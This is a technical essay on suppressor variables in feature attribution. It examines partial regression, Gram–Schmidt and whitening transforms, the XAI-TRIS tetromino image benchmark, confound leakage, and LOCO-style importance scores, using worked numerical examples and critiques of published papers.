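A suppressor has zero covariance with the target, so its residual gets a weight of zero, however many features there are. Its residual also gets zero weight in the best linear classifier for two normally distributed classes with equal covariance, because that classifier's weights are proportional to those from regression. Both results require only that the features' covariance matrix be invertible. If one feature is an exact linear combination of others, its residual is zero for every data point, and the residuals no longer determine the original features.

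A case with three features confirms the rule. Let z be the target and d and e two disturbances, all independent with a variance of 1, and let

x1 = z + d

x2 = d + e

x3 = e

Neither x2 nor x3 is associated with z. The best model computes x1 − x2 + x3 = z, using x2 to remove d from x1 and x3 to remove the unwanted e that x2 brings in. Both suppressors get weights as large as that of the informative feature. The residuals are

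r1 = x1 − x2 + x3 = z

r2 = x2 − x1/2 − x3 = (d − z)/2

r3 = x3 + x1/3 − 2·x2/3 = (z − d + e)/3

The model trained on these residuals has weights of 1, 0 and 0. But r2 now correlates with the target at −0.71, and r3 at 0.58. The residuals are also more strongly correlated with one another than the features were:

| Pair | Original features | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.58 |
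| 2 and 3 | 0.71 | −0.82 |

Clark and colleagues suggest in their discussion that whitening methods can protect against suppressors in general only if the independent signals and noises don't outnumber the features, and they say partial regression in two dimensions meets this condition. Partial regression doesn't need the condition. The two-feature example itself violates it, because the two noises are only partly correlated, so there are three independent sources for two features.

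However, the background features may contain a trace of the signal after partial regression. This trace does not depend on the number of features, and r2 already contains it in the two-feature example. Because of the trace, the residual is associated with the target, but it still adds nothing to the best linear model.

### Large factors and small samples

The factor P_jj can make the weights on residuals very uneven. In the earlier eleven-sensor example, partial regression gives the suppressor a weight of zero and each of the ten informative sensors a weight of about 90.

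The informative sensors need such large weights because their residuals contain hardly any signal. The other sensors predict almost everything in an informative sensor except its own noise. With normally distributed noise, an informative sensor's residual has an AUROC of only 0.51, while the suppressor's residual has an AUROC of 0.92. An analyst who examined the residuals one at a time would therefore pick the only sensor that does not respond to the target.

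Partial regression also magnifies chance correlations. Suppose a suppressor and the target each have a variance of 1 and a chance correlation of 0.1, which is typical in a sample of 100 cases. If the other features predict 99 percent of the suppressor's variance, its residual gets a weight of about 10. Rescaling the residual to a variance of 1 reduces the weight to 1, still more than the 0.86 that r1 gets after the same rescaling in the two-feature example.

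This can easily happen in images with smooth backgrounds, where a pixel's neighbours predict its brightness almost perfectly. The activation pattern avoids the problem because it does not divide by the residual variance.

### Proxies become suppressors

Partial regression also works in the other direction. In the earlier case where x2 is a proxy for x1, it contains 0.8 of the target in addition to its noise:

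x1 = y + n1

x2 = 0.8·y + n2

The best model gives x2 a weight of zero. The residual of x2 is x2 − 0.8·x1 = n2 − 0.8·n1, which contains no information about the target and has an AUROC of 0.5.

Yet the model trained on residuals gives x2's residual a weight of 2.22, almost as much as the 2.28 for x1's residual, x1 − 0.98·x2. Subtracting x2 from x1 cancels most of the target and adds a lot of noise from x2. The model needs x2's residual to remove this noise, so partial regression has created a suppressor in data that had none.

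If an attribution method highlights this residual, the score is correct for the original x2, which is associated with the target, but incorrect for the residual. Anyone who uses partial regression to protect explanations from suppressors therefore has to know that the data contain no proxies, or apply the scores only to the original features.

### Regressing in one direction only

An analyst can also leave one feature as it is and replace only the other with its residual. With more features, the Gram–Schmidt procedure keeps the first and replaces each later one with its residual from a regression on all the features before it. *Linear Model and Extensions* describes the procedure as a sequence of least-squares fits. The resulting features are all uncorrelated.

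The table shows every combination for the two-feature example. The last column gives the AUROC of the second feature alone.

| Features in the model | Correlation | Weight of the second | AUROC of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.57 | −0.59 | 0.50 |
| r1 and r2 | −0.57 | 0 | 0.78 |
| r1 and x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| x1 and r2 | 0 | −0.59 | 0.78 |

Replacing x1 with r1 always makes the second feature's weight zero. Replacing x2 with r2 doesn't change that weight and only adds the target to the feature, so this half of partial regression is at best useless in this example.

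The ideal solution is to regress x1 on x2, replace x1 with the residual r1, and leave x2 unchanged. The features are then uncorrelated, r1 contains all the useful information, and x2 is still pure noise with a weight of zero. In the reverse order, x1 stays unchanged and the residual r2 replaces x2. The weight of x1 then falls from 0.74 to 0.5, while r2 keeps the weight of −0.59, so the suppressor's weight is now larger in absolute value.

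Brain researchers have met the same problem. *Orthogonalization of Regressors in fMRI Models* (Mumford, Poline and Poldrack, 2015) discusses brain-scan experiments in which feedback always follows a stimulus, so the predicted responses to the two overlap. Many researchers believe they should replace the feedback variable with its residual after regressing it on the stimulus variable. In a simulation, this left the estimated effect of feedback unchanged but raised the estimated effect of the stimulus to about 3, the sum of the two true effects. Up to version 8, the widely used program SPM applied such a procedure automatically in certain analyses, so the results depended on the order in which researchers entered their variables.

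Clark and colleagues test Cholesky whitening, which is Gram–Schmidt followed by rescaling every feature to a variance of 1. They conclude that it fails to remove the suppressor, and they report non-zero weights for x2 in both orders. But their formula for the order that starts with x2 swaps the two features without swapping their class averages. When the averages are swapped too, x2 gets a weight of zero, so Cholesky whitening can remove the suppressor in this example, as partial regression does.

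The analyst has to know which feature is the suppressor to choose the right order, though. They could check which features are uncorrelated with the target and put those first, but that check already separates the suppressor from the informative feature, so the regression adds nothing.

Sometimes the features can be ordered by when they were measured. *Adjustment for time-invariant and time-varying confounders in ‘unexplained residuals’ models* examines studies that measure the same quantity repeatedly, and regresses each measurement on all the earlier ones. This would suit the brain decoder that subtracts activity before a stimulus from activity after it, because the earlier activity is the suppressor. It would fail if the disturbance were measured last.

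An analyst who puts all suppressors first still has to order the informative features. In the example with eleven sensors, the first informative sensor after the suppressor accounts for 99 percent of the target's variation, and the second adds about half a percent. The ten informative sensors are equally good, so it is arbitrary which one comes first and gets nearly all the credit.

### Importance by decorrelation in random forests

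Gerstorfer, Krieg and Hahn-Klimroth (2023), in *A Notion of Feature Importance by Decorrelation and Detection of Trends*, try to avoid choosing an order by averaging over many. Their method is for random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. To score a feature, it takes these steps:

1. Put the feature last and the others in random order.
2. Replace each feature by its residual after prediction from the residuals that come before it. The prediction can come from Gram–Schmidt or from another random forest.
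3. Train a random forest on the residuals, and record how much the splits on the last one reduce the spread of the target.
4. Repeat this for several orders, 20 in the experiments, and take the average.
5. Multiply the average by the correlation between the target and the predictions of a forest that uses only the original feature.

At the end, all scores are rescaled so that they add up to 1.

In Gram–Schmidt, the last feature is always regressed on all the others, so its residual does not depend on their order. The method therefore scores the same residuals as partial regression. For x2, the suppressor, that residual is r2. The forest would use r2, so x2 would get a high score without the last step.

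The last step gives x2 a score of zero if the correlation is measured on new cases. The published algorithm does not mention using new cases, and a random forest can reproduce much of its training data even from a feature that is pure noise. A user should therefore measure the correlation on cases that were not used for training.

The tests on artificial data used three informative features and three noisy copies of the strongest one. Both the new scores and permutation importance gave a slightly noisy copy about as much credit as the original, and more than the two weaker informative features. The new scores also gave a very noisy copy substantially more credit than permutation importance did. Gerstorfer and colleagues count this in favour of their method and recommend it for data with highly dependent features. That is reasonable on the data-centred view, because a noisy copy is associated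 with the target. But the scores would mislead a reader who wants to know what each feature adds to the others.

The Gram–Schmidt results are also in doubt because the printed formula subtracts from each feature a multiple of the feature itself, instead of multiples of the earlier residuals. This only rescales the features and leaves their correlations unchanged. If the code has the same mistake, these results do not test decorrelation.

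A more recent method, *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), transforms the features into independent variables, measures the importance of those variables, and then attributes it to the original features. The paper warns that the scores do not measure how much a feature adds to a prediction, so they should not be used to select features.

### When the model is not linear

The rule for weights also applies to the gradients of a non-linear model if the model trained on residuals learns the same function as before. The gradient for residual j is then P_jj times the sum of the original gradients, each multiplied by its feature's covariance with x_j.

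This works well for the earlier problem with two signals, where x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the target is the sign of s1·s2. The first two residuals are exactly s1 and s2, so the best model multiplies them and does not use the third. PatternLocal, which uses only nearby cases, could not reduce the suppressor's score to zero on this problem.

Partial regression fails if the noise enters the features non-linearly. Let x1 = y + n² and x2 = n, where n is normally distributed with mean zero. The two features are uncorrelated, so each is its own residual and partial regression changes nothing. The best model is x1 − x2², which still depends on the suppressor x2. Partial regression also doesn't change the two coins whose product is the target, since they are uncorrelated too.

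Non-linear models can also find patterns that linear regression leaves behind or creates. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) reports such a case from mobile health data, where the researchers used regression to remove the effect of age from each feature. The four features that had been least important to a random forest then became the four most important. They also had the strongest non-linear association with age. One of them was binary, and subtracting an age trend from it strengthened its association with both age and the disease, although its correlation with age was now zero.

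Hamdan, Love and colleagues studied this effect systematically in *Confound-leakage* (2023). In their most extreme test, they regressed every feature on the target itself and trained models on the residuals. A linear model should then be unable to predict the target, and logistic regression did become less accurate. But the AUROC of a small decision tree trained on bank data rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the features to remove any information about the target, the AUROC still rose from 0.48 to 0.99.

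The residuals in the bank data were almost identical to the original features, with a typical correlation of 0.99. But many features took only a few distinct values, and the regression shifted those values by slightly different amounts in each class. The tree could use these tiny differences to separate the classes. In the same test, random forests improved on seven of ten standard datasets. With weaker stand-ins for the target, five of the ten showed signs of leakage.

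*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a milder case in practice. Predictions of test performance improved slightly when the researchers removed the effects of sex, age and education. This should have taken useful information away, so they suspect leakage.

Partial regression cannot leak information in quite the same way, because it never uses the target. Together, the residuals contain only information that was already in the features. But partial regression does use other features that contain information about the target, so an individual residual can gain information that its feature lacked. A non-linear model that fails to find the best solution may well use such a residual, even though the best linear model would ignore it.

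### What an answer key based on residuals would mean

A benchmark builder could use residuals to define the ground truth in two ways. The first is to list the features whose residuals have a nonzero weight in the best linear model. By the two formulas for the weights, these are the features that correlate with the target. The second is to list the features whose residuals correlate with the target, which are the features that have a nonzero weight when the model uses the original features.

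| Feature | Its residual has a weight | Its residual correlates with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | no | yes |
| Proxy | yes | no |
| Informative feature that adds to the others | yes | yes |
| One of two coins whose product is the target | no | no |

The middle column gives the data-centred key, restricted to linear associations. It correctly leaves out suppressors, but the builder could have made the same list without any residuals, by correlating each feature with the target. The last column gives the model-centred key for the best linear model. It lists the inputs that improve that model's prediction when all the others are known, so it includes suppressors.

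Neither key settles whether x2 is important, because partial regression only swaps their answers. Gram–Schmidt makes the keys agree, because when features are uncorrelated, the ones with nonzero weights are the ones that correlate with the target. But the answer depends on which feature the analyst starts with, since starting with x2 makes only r1 important, while starting with x1 makes both features important.

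It must also be clear what each key lists. In an image of 64 pixels, the residual of one pixel can be a mixture of all 64. A map that shows the residual's score at the original pixel's position can lead readers to treat the residual and the pixel as the same thing. Clark and colleagues draw such maps in their image experiments and evaluate them against the pixels that originally contained the signal. That key is correct for the weights of an ideal linear model. However, a background pixel's residual may contain some of the signal, and the key would still count any importance given to that residual as an error.

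## Tetromino images before and after decorrelation

In the two-feature example, partial regression reduces the suppressor's weight to zero. Clark and colleagues also tested it on images, along with four transforms that fully decorrelate the features, and it was one of the two weakest methods. The images come from a benchmark that *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) introduced to measure how often attribution methods highlight the wrong pixels.

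### Four tasks, two backgrounds

Each image shows one or two tetrominoes on a noisy background. The whitening study uses the small version of the benchmark, with 8 by 8 pixels, so each shape covers 4 of the 64 pixels. A classifier has to tell two classes apart in one of four tasks:

1. In the linear task, images of one class have a T near the top left corner, and images of the other have an L near the bottom right. The researchers add the shape to the background.
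2. The multiplicative task puts the same shapes in the same places, but they pull the background pixels beneath them toward zero. A pixel's average brightness is then the same in both classes, so a linear classifier fails.
3. In the moving task, a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations.
4. In the XOR task ("exclusive or"), every image contains both shapes. For one class the researchers add both or subtract both, and for the other they add one and subtract the other.

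In the white background, each pixel's noise is independent of the rest. In the smoothed background, a Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The filter has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, which is wide for an image 8 pixels across. If the filter mirrors the image at the edges, a common default, just four smooth patterns of light and dark account for 99 percent of the background's variation.

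Smoothing creates the suppressors. A tetromino pixel contains the shape plus some background, like x1. A pixel beside the shape contains only background, like x2, and smoothing makes that background nearly the same as the tetromino pixel's. A classifier can therefore subtract the neighbouring pixel to make the shape clearer. In white noise, the two pixels' backgrounds are uncorrelated, so subtracting the neighbour doesn't help.

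### The scores and the edge filters

The answer key, or mask, is the set of tetromino pixels. In the three tasks with fixed positions, it contains both shapes, even if the image shows only one, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. In the task where the shapes move, each image's mask contains only the four pixels of the shape shown.

To measure precision, the researchers take the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contains, and calculate the share that lie in the mask. Random scores would have a precision of about 1 in 8 with fixed shapes and 1 in 16 with moving ones. The other score is based on the earth mover's distance, which the tests of PatternLocal also used. Clark and colleagues subtract the normalised distance from 1, so a perfect map scores 1. Even a uniformly grey map scores well above zero, because the distance from most pixels to a shape is much smaller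 than the width of the image.

Both scores penalise an explanation for leaving out tetromino pixels, even though Clark and colleagues call an explanation correct if it highlights any subset of those pixels and nothing else. A map with all its importance on the T and none on the L would do worse on one score because half of that importance would have to be moved across the image to the L, and on the other because the last four of its top eight pixels would be arbitrary.

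In the XAI-TRIS paper, Clark and colleagues also scored two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters, which process the image without using the model. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the moving and XOR tasks.

The filter does well because it compares each pixel with the average of its neighbours. The difference is large at the edge of a shape and close to zero where the background is smooth. In effect, the filter is a crude partial regression with weights that are fixed rather than fitted. It does not use the classifier, so it cannot explain the classifier's decisions. A good score on this benchmark is therefore evidence that a map highlights the shape, but not that it reflects how the classifier works.

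### Infinitely many ways to whiten

Whitening replaces the features with uncorrelated linear mixtures of them, each with a variance of 1. In an earlier abstract of the whitening study, Clark and colleagues explain that they tried it because attribution methods do not credit uninformative features when all features are mutually independent. Whitening only guarantees that the mixtures are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence.

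It also leaves a choice open. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, a matrix W whitens them when WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, explain that infinitely many matrices meet this condition, because whitened features can be rotated in any direction and stay white. The four transforms in the study differ in the rotation, or in scaling:

- Sphering uses W = Σ^(−1/2), the symmetric matrix that gives Σ⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. Kessy and colleagues prove that it keeps the new features as close as possible to the old ones in total squared distance.
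- Symmetric orthogonalisation applies the same formula to the overlap matrix, which contains the average products of the features without first subtracting their means. Clark and colleagues centre the data beforehand, which makes the overlap matrix equal to the covariance matrix.
- Correlation-based whitening standardises the features and then applies the formula to their correlation matrix. Of all whitening transforms, it gives the highest average correlation between each new feature and its original. Clark and colleagues call it optimal signal preservation.
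- Cholesky whitening is Gram–Schmidt followed by rescaling, so only the first feature stays unmixed.

Kessy and colleagues compared the transforms on four measurements of 150 iris flowers. With correlation-based whitening, the correlation between each new feature and its original ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. Their version of Cholesky whitening leaves the last feature, petal width, intact, so its correlation was 1.00, but the correlation for petal length was only 0.27.

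For the two-feature example, correlation-based whitening gives

z1 = 0.82·x1 − 0.36·x2

z2 = 1.16·x2 − 0.25·x1

The table compares the best linear models before and after whitening. The middle column gives the size of the second feature's weight divided by the first's, and the last column shows how well the second feature separates the classes by itself.

| Features | Relative weight of the second | AUROC of the second |
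|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Standardised | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Cholesky, x1 first | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sphering | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Correlation-based | 0.31 | 0.64 |

Symmetric orthogonalisation, as defined above, gives the same result as sphering. The formula Clark and colleagues print for their implementation keeps each feature's original variance and gives 0.43 once the features are standardised.

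None of these transforms removes the suppressor's weight, and all of them mix some of the target into the second feature. Cholesky whitening with x1 first makes the relative weight larger than standardising alone does.

### When weights equal correlations

The formula for the best linear weights contains the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. For whitened features that matrix is the identity, so each weight is the feature's covariance with the target. In the two-feature example the target has a variance of 1, so the covariance is also the correlation.

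*High-Dimensional Regression and Variable Selection Using CAR Scores* (Zuber and Strimmer, 2010) bases a measure of importance on this identity. A CAR score is the correlation between the target and a feature after correlation-based whitening, and the squared scores add up to R². Here the scores are 0.82 and −0.25. Their squares, 0.67 and 0.06, add up to the same R² of 0.74 as before.

As with Gram–Schmidt, the data-centred and model-centred views therefore agree on which of the decorrelated features, z1 and z2, are important, at least for linear relationships. An attribution method that highlights z2 is right on either view, since z2 contains some of the target and the model uses it, but it is an error to report that score as the importance of x2.

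That label is misleading here because z2, unlike x2, is associated with the target, and the score is supposed to measure that association. The label seems natural because z2 correlates 0.96 with x2. Kessy and colleagues argue that features this close to the originals keep their interpretation, which is reasonable for most purposes.

The rotation also determines how much importance each feature gets. Every whitening of the two features yields weights whose squares add up to 0.74, and the choice of rotation can give the second feature any part of that total, from none to all of it. Cholesky whitening gives it 0.24 when x1 comes first and 0 when x2 comes first.

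Correlation-based whitening has the advantage of not needing an order. With two features, its effect on a suppressor follows a simple formula. If r is the correlation between the features, the suppressor's relative weight is r for standardised features and

r / (1 + √(1 − r²))

after whitening. A weak correlation makes this about half of r, so whitening halves the problem. At r = 0.95 it is still 0.72, so whitening helps least where the features share the most noise.

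Correlation-based whitening also does not repair the ranking in the example with eleven sensors. It gives each of the ten informative sensors a weight of 0.26 and the suppressor a weight of −0.57. The suppressor still ranks first, although its weight is now about twice as large as theirs in magnitude, down from seven times.

Zuber and Strimmer describe the CAR score as intermediate between a correlation and a regression weight, and they accept that it gives nonzero scores to some features whose weight is zero. In one of their simulations, a variable with zero weight has a correlation of 0.36 with the outcome and gets a score of 0.15, which they defend because the variable is informative. A suppressor also gets a nonzero score because of its weight, but the same defence doesn't apply because its correlation with the outcome is zero.

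Zuber and Strimmer (2009) designed an earlier version of the score for two classes in *Gene ranking and biomarker discovery under correlation*. It uses the correlations within each class, which are 0.8 instead of 0.57 in the two-feature example, and this raises the suppressor's relative weight from 0.31 to 0.5. The weight therefore depends on which correlation the analyst removes, even when the formula is the same.

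### Results on the images

For the image experiments, Clark and colleagues generated 10,000 images per dataset. They used logistic regression, a four-layer fully connected network, and a four-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. They trained a new model for every transform and required a test accuracy of at least 80 percent. Then they applied sixteen attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients, several versions of SHAP, permutation importance and PatternNet.

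The scores appear only in plots, without exact values. Averaged over tasks and methods, precision fell when smoothed backgrounds replaced white ones, as expected if suppressors mislead the methods. Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and correlation-based whitening brought both scores almost back to their white-background levels. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening sometimes helped, but less.

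The three successful transforms differ only in scale when all features have the same variance. That should nearly hold here, because smoothing treats all pixels alike except those near the edges. Clark and colleagues found nearly the same results for symmetric orthogonalisation and correlation-based whitening. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing three approaches than five.

The improvement also varied by method. Clark and colleagues plotted all sixteen methods separately and called the gain from symmetric orthogonalisation slight and inconsistent. Some of the gain may come from the models, because whitening is known to make networks easier to train, and a better model may rely more on the shapes. The accuracy threshold doesn't rule this out, since networks with 80 percent and 99 percent accuracy both pass it.

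### Why did partial regression do badly?

Clark and colleagues suggest that partial regression fell short because it does not fully decorrelate the features, but that cannot be the full explanation. In the two-feature example, r2 gets no weight even though the residuals r1 and r2 have a correlation of −0.57, while the transforms that remove all correlation still leave the second feature with a nonzero weight.

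Remaining correlation can still do harm during training. Plain gradient descent improves the weights in small steps. When they start at zero, the first step moves each weight in proportion to its feature's covariance with the target. For whitened features, these covariances are already proportional to the best linear weights, so the stopping point matters little. For r1 and r2, they are 1 and −0.4. The suppressor's residual therefore starts with a weight 40 percent the size of r1's and loses it only as training converges, which can take extremely long when features are strongly correlated. Clark and colleagues used Adam, a refined version of gradient descent, and kept the model with the lowest validation error from 500 rounds. That model is not guaranteed to be close to the ideal one in the algebra.

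Smoothing makes this much worse, because it leaves the covariance matrix nearly singular, so some patterns of pixels hardly vary. Each pixel's residual is then tiny. Sphering divides every pattern by its standard deviation, which makes all patterns equally strong. Partial regression in effect divides by the variance, so a pattern with a thousandth of another's standard deviation comes out a thousand times stronger than the other. The residual images therefore consist largely of patterns that were barely present in the originals, possibly including rounding errors.

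The study's safeguard is too weak to prevent this. If the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix (the variance in the direction where the data vary least) is below 10⁻¹⁶, Clark and colleagues add a small number, only slightly larger than that eigenvalue, to the matrix's diagonal. For partial regression, they use a pseudo-inverse, which returns a solution even when the data do not determine a unique one.

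Near-singularity may also explain why the three symmetric transforms did so well. Tetrominoes have sharp edges, so most of their pattern lies outside the few smooth patterns that make up the background. Sphering shrinks the smooth patterns and leaves the sharp part of the shapes largely intact. In the linear task, the best weights on the whitened pixels are therefore close to the difference between the two shapes, minus its smooth part, and are largest on the mask. This depends on a smooth background and sharp shapes. The eleven sensors have no such contrast, and the suppressor still ranks highest there.

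Cholesky whitening depends on the order of the pixels, a limitation Clark and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only one order, row by row from the top left. In the linear task, the T's pixels come long before the L's in that order. Once the T's pixels have revealed the class, the L's pixels add almost nothing, just as the first informative sensor leaves little for the other nine to add. The map may then omit the L, which would worsen both scores even though no suppressor is involved. Omissions are probably not the whole explanation, since Clark and colleagues also saw importance outside the shapes.

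Two other suggestions in the study apply equally to all the transforms. One is that independent sources must not outnumber features, a condition the linear task violates with 65 sources (the target and 64 noises) for 64 pixels. Clark and colleagues also point out that the transforms remove only linear dependence, while three of the four tasks are non-linear. In the multiplicative task, for instance, no pixel correlates with the class, so the rule for weights on residuals does not help.

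Clark and colleagues also divide each image by its largest absolute pixel value, and again after each transform, which can bring back correlation. Suppose two features take the values (2, 2) or (−2, −2) in a fifth of cases and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in the rest, with both signs equally common. They are uncorrelated, but after the division their correlation is −0.6. Since the images are rescaled the same way after every transform, rescaling probably explains less of the gap than the singular covariance does.

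The clearest test would be a linear classifier on the linear task, where partial regression should do best if the covariance matrix can be inverted reliably. Clark and colleagues plot the scores for each task, but in the text they compare the transforms mainly by their average score over all four tasks. A narrower filter would help separate the explanations, because it would still create suppressors while making the covariance matrix easier to invert.

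### Is the mask still the right answer?

Clark and colleagues say that the mask follows the data-centred definition. It does in the linear and multiplicative tasks, at least before rescaling, but not in the XOR task. There, each shape is added as often as it is subtracted in both classes, so a single pixel gives no information about the class, just as one coin gives none when the target is the product of two coins. A mask that strictly followed the definition would therefore be empty for this task.

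The moving task has a similar problem. If all positions and orientations are equally likely, a T covers each of the 16 pixels in the middle of the image exactly as often as an L does. None of those pixels by itself is associated with the class, yet the mask includes them whenever a shape covers them. The mask is sensible in both tasks because it ignores the strict rule, to which Martin and Haufe object.

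Rescaling makes the mask slightly wrong even in the linear task. Suppose the background under the T is +1 or −1, a neighbouring pixel has the same background, and the T adds 1. When the background is +1, the T pixel reaches 2 and rescaling halves the neighbour to 0.5. When the background is −1, the T pixel is 0 and the neighbour stays at −1. The neighbour therefore averages −0.25 in images with a T, but zero in images with an L in the far corner, where the background is independent. This makes the neighbour, a suppressor, weakly informative, but any importance assigned to it still counts as an error under the mask.

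A more basic difficulty is that whitening mixes pixels. For the smoothed background alone, again with mirrored edges, the average correlation between a pixel and its whitened version is only about 0.24, so the whitened pixels are much less correlated with their originals than z2 is with x2. No other whitening method would give a higher average, because correlation-based whitening maximises it.

A strict key for the whitened images would list every mixture associated with the class, possibly all 64. The tetromino mask works as an approximation because whitening leaves the sharp shapes mostly in place. A high score after whitening means that the signal remained near the shape and the attribution method found it there.

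### Translating the weights back

An analyst can avoid mixed features by translating the explanation back to the original features. If a linear model has weights β on the whitened features, its weights on the originals are Wᵀβ. In the two-feature example, these are 0.74 and −0.59 for every whitening transform. The suppressor regains its full weight because whitening does not change what the best model computes.

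Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026) translate weights back in this way in *Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models Through Feature Whitening*. They trained logistic regressions on brain scans to recognise bipolar disorder (861 participants) and schizophrenia (604 participants). They used 280 volumes of grey matter and fluid in different brain regions as features, and whitened them only in pairs, such as the left and right hippocampus, or the grey matter and fluid of one region. For left-right pairs, they removed only part of the correlation, in case the disease itself affects it.

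Whitening hardly changed how well the models separated patients from healthy people. The AUROC went from 0.764 to 0.762 for bipolar disorder and from 0.817 to 0.810 for schizophrenia. The weights moved closer to the regions that ENIGMA, an international research consortium, had found to be affected. But for schizophrenia, the overall agreement with ENIGMA was still not statistically significant, which Petiton and colleagues attribute to differences between brain atlases.

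In an ideal model, translating the weights back to the original features undoes the whitening, so the change in the weights must come largely from the penalty on large weights, which acts differently on whitened features. Petiton and colleagues expect that whitening all the features at once would give results close to activation patterns. In the two-feature example, however, full whitening moves the translated weights away from the activation pattern of 1 and 0. Linear regression with a penalty of 1 gives the original features weights in the ratio 1 to −0.4, which is closer to that pattern than the unpenalised ratio of 1 to −0.8. After full whitening, the same penalty shrinks both weights by the same proportion, so the translated weights return to the ratio 1 to −0.8.

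## Importance measured as if the features were independent

Whitening and partial regression give the model new features. Some statisticians instead keep the original features and correct for correlation in either the distribution of the data or the importance score. They are concerned less with suppressors than with proxies that look important because they are correlated with a feature that matters, and with features that matter but score low because a correlated feature can replace them.

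The proxy example from the discussion of partial regression has the same noises as the two-feature example, so the two make a good pair for comparing these corrections:

x1 = y + n1

x2 = 0.8·y + n2

Since the noises have a correlation of 0.8, x2 is 0.8·x1 plus noise that is unrelated to both x1 and y. The best linear model is 0.5·x1, with an R² of 0.50. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from each example's best linear model.

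### Leaving a feature out

LOCO (leave out covariates, "covariate" being another word for feature) compares a model trained on all the features with one trained on all but one. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it as

LOCO of feature j = E[(y − μ₋j(x))²] − E[(y − μ(x))²]

where μ is the best prediction from all the features, μ₋j is the best prediction without feature j, and E is the average over cases. When the target has a variance of 1, as here, LOCO is the drop in R².

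In the two-feature example, x1 scores 0.74 and the suppressor scores 0.24. In the proxy example, x2 scores 0, which is appropriate if a redundant feature should get no credit. But x1 scores only 0.11, although it is the only feature the model uses. Its score is low because a model without x1 can use x2 instead, which reaches an R² of 0.39 by itself.

For a linear model, LOCO is the squared weight times the variance of the feature's residual after regression on the others:

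LOCO of feature j = w_j²·Var(r_j)

Verdinelli and Wasserman call the first factor the feature's intrinsic importance and the effect of the second "correlation distortion". The distortion can be extreme. In the eleven-sensor example, leaving out one of the ten informative sensors lowers R² by about 0.0001, while leaving out the suppressor lowers it by 0.5.

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a milder case in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring importance. Their target is 2·x1 + x3 plus a little noise, and x2 correlates 0.8 with x1 but does not appear in the formula. Permutation importance in a random forest gives x1 a score of 6.67 and x3 a score of 1.82, a ratio of 3.7, which is close to the squared coefficients' ratio of 4. With LOCO the scores are 0.75 and 0.50, a ratio of only 1.5, because x2 can partly replace x1. x2 itself scores close to zero with LOCO and 0.15 with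 permutation importance.

Some researchers recommend Shapley values as a remedy, since they divide the credit among correlated features. Verdinelli and Wasserman object that this replaces one distortion with another. Suppose ten features are identical and the target is x1 plus noise. LOCO gives x1 zero, and its Shapley value is a tenth of the explained variance. Now suppose that the target is instead the sum of the other nine features plus noise. If each feature has a variance of 1, they explain a variance of 81, and x1 gets a Shapley value of 8.1 despite a coefficient of zero. (The paper's printed formula gives 100, more than there is to divide, but the point stands.)

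These examples assume that x1 has its own coefficient. If ten columns are identical, no data can show which of them the target depends on. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that the importance of x1 is then impossible to estimate, and they prefer this outcome to a small score that readers may take at face value.

### Changing the distribution

Decorrelated LOCO is what LOCO would be if the feature were independent of all the others and the target still depended on the features in the same way. Let w be the feature and z the rest. The real data have a joint distribution p(w, z), which Verdinelli and Wasserman replace with the product p(w)·p(z):

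decorrelated LOCO = ∬ (μ(w, z) − μ0(z))² p(w) p(z) dw dz / Var(w)

Here μ0(z) is the prediction for z averaged over all values of w. For a linear model the formula simplifies in three steps:

1. Write the prediction as μ(w, z) = βw + g(z), where β is the weight of w and g(z) is the contribution of the other features.
2. Averaging over w gives μ0(z) = β·E[w] + g(z), so the difference between the two predictions is β·(w − E[w]).
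3. The average square of that difference is β²·Var(w). Dividing by Var(w) leaves β².

Decorrelated LOCO is therefore the squared coefficient. In the proxy example, it is 0.25 for x1 and still 0 for the proxy, x2, which no longer reduces the score of x1. In the two-feature example, where the weights are 0.74 and −0.59, the scores are 0.54 for x1 and 0.35 for the suppressor.

The score of x1 depends on its units. If both features have a variance of 1, the scores are 1.08 and 0.35. Their ratio is the same as for ordinary LOCO, so the correction has not reduced the suppressor's share. In a linear model, decorrelated LOCO equals half the error that shuffling the feature adds, divided by the feature's variance, so it has the same weakness as permutation importance.

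Half of the cases with x2 = 2 have y = +1 in the real data, but only about 15 percent do in the hypothetical distribution. Once x1 varies independently of x2, subtracting x2 no longer cancels noise, and x2 appears to lower the target. Removing the correlation turns the suppressor into an informative feature, much as partial regression put some of the target into the suppressor's residual.

One of Verdinelli and Wasserman's examples contains a suppressor, although they use it to make a different point. The target is 5·w minus twice the sum of twenty other features, plus noise. Every feature has a variance of 1, and every pair of features has the same correlation ρ. The covariance of w with the target is 5 − 40ρ, which is zero when ρ = 0.125. At that correlation w is a classical suppressor, yet its squared coefficient is 25, compared with 4 for each informative feature. Verdinelli and Wasserman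 treat 25 as the true importance of w at every correlation, and they count it as an error that random forests give lower values as ρ rises.

This follows from the three axioms they propose. A feature's importance should be zero exactly when the best prediction does not depend on that feature, it should not change with the feature's correlation with the others, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. They admit that the third axiom is debatable. Under the second, importance cannot distinguish a weight that cancels noise from one that reflects a signal, because only the correlations show the difference.

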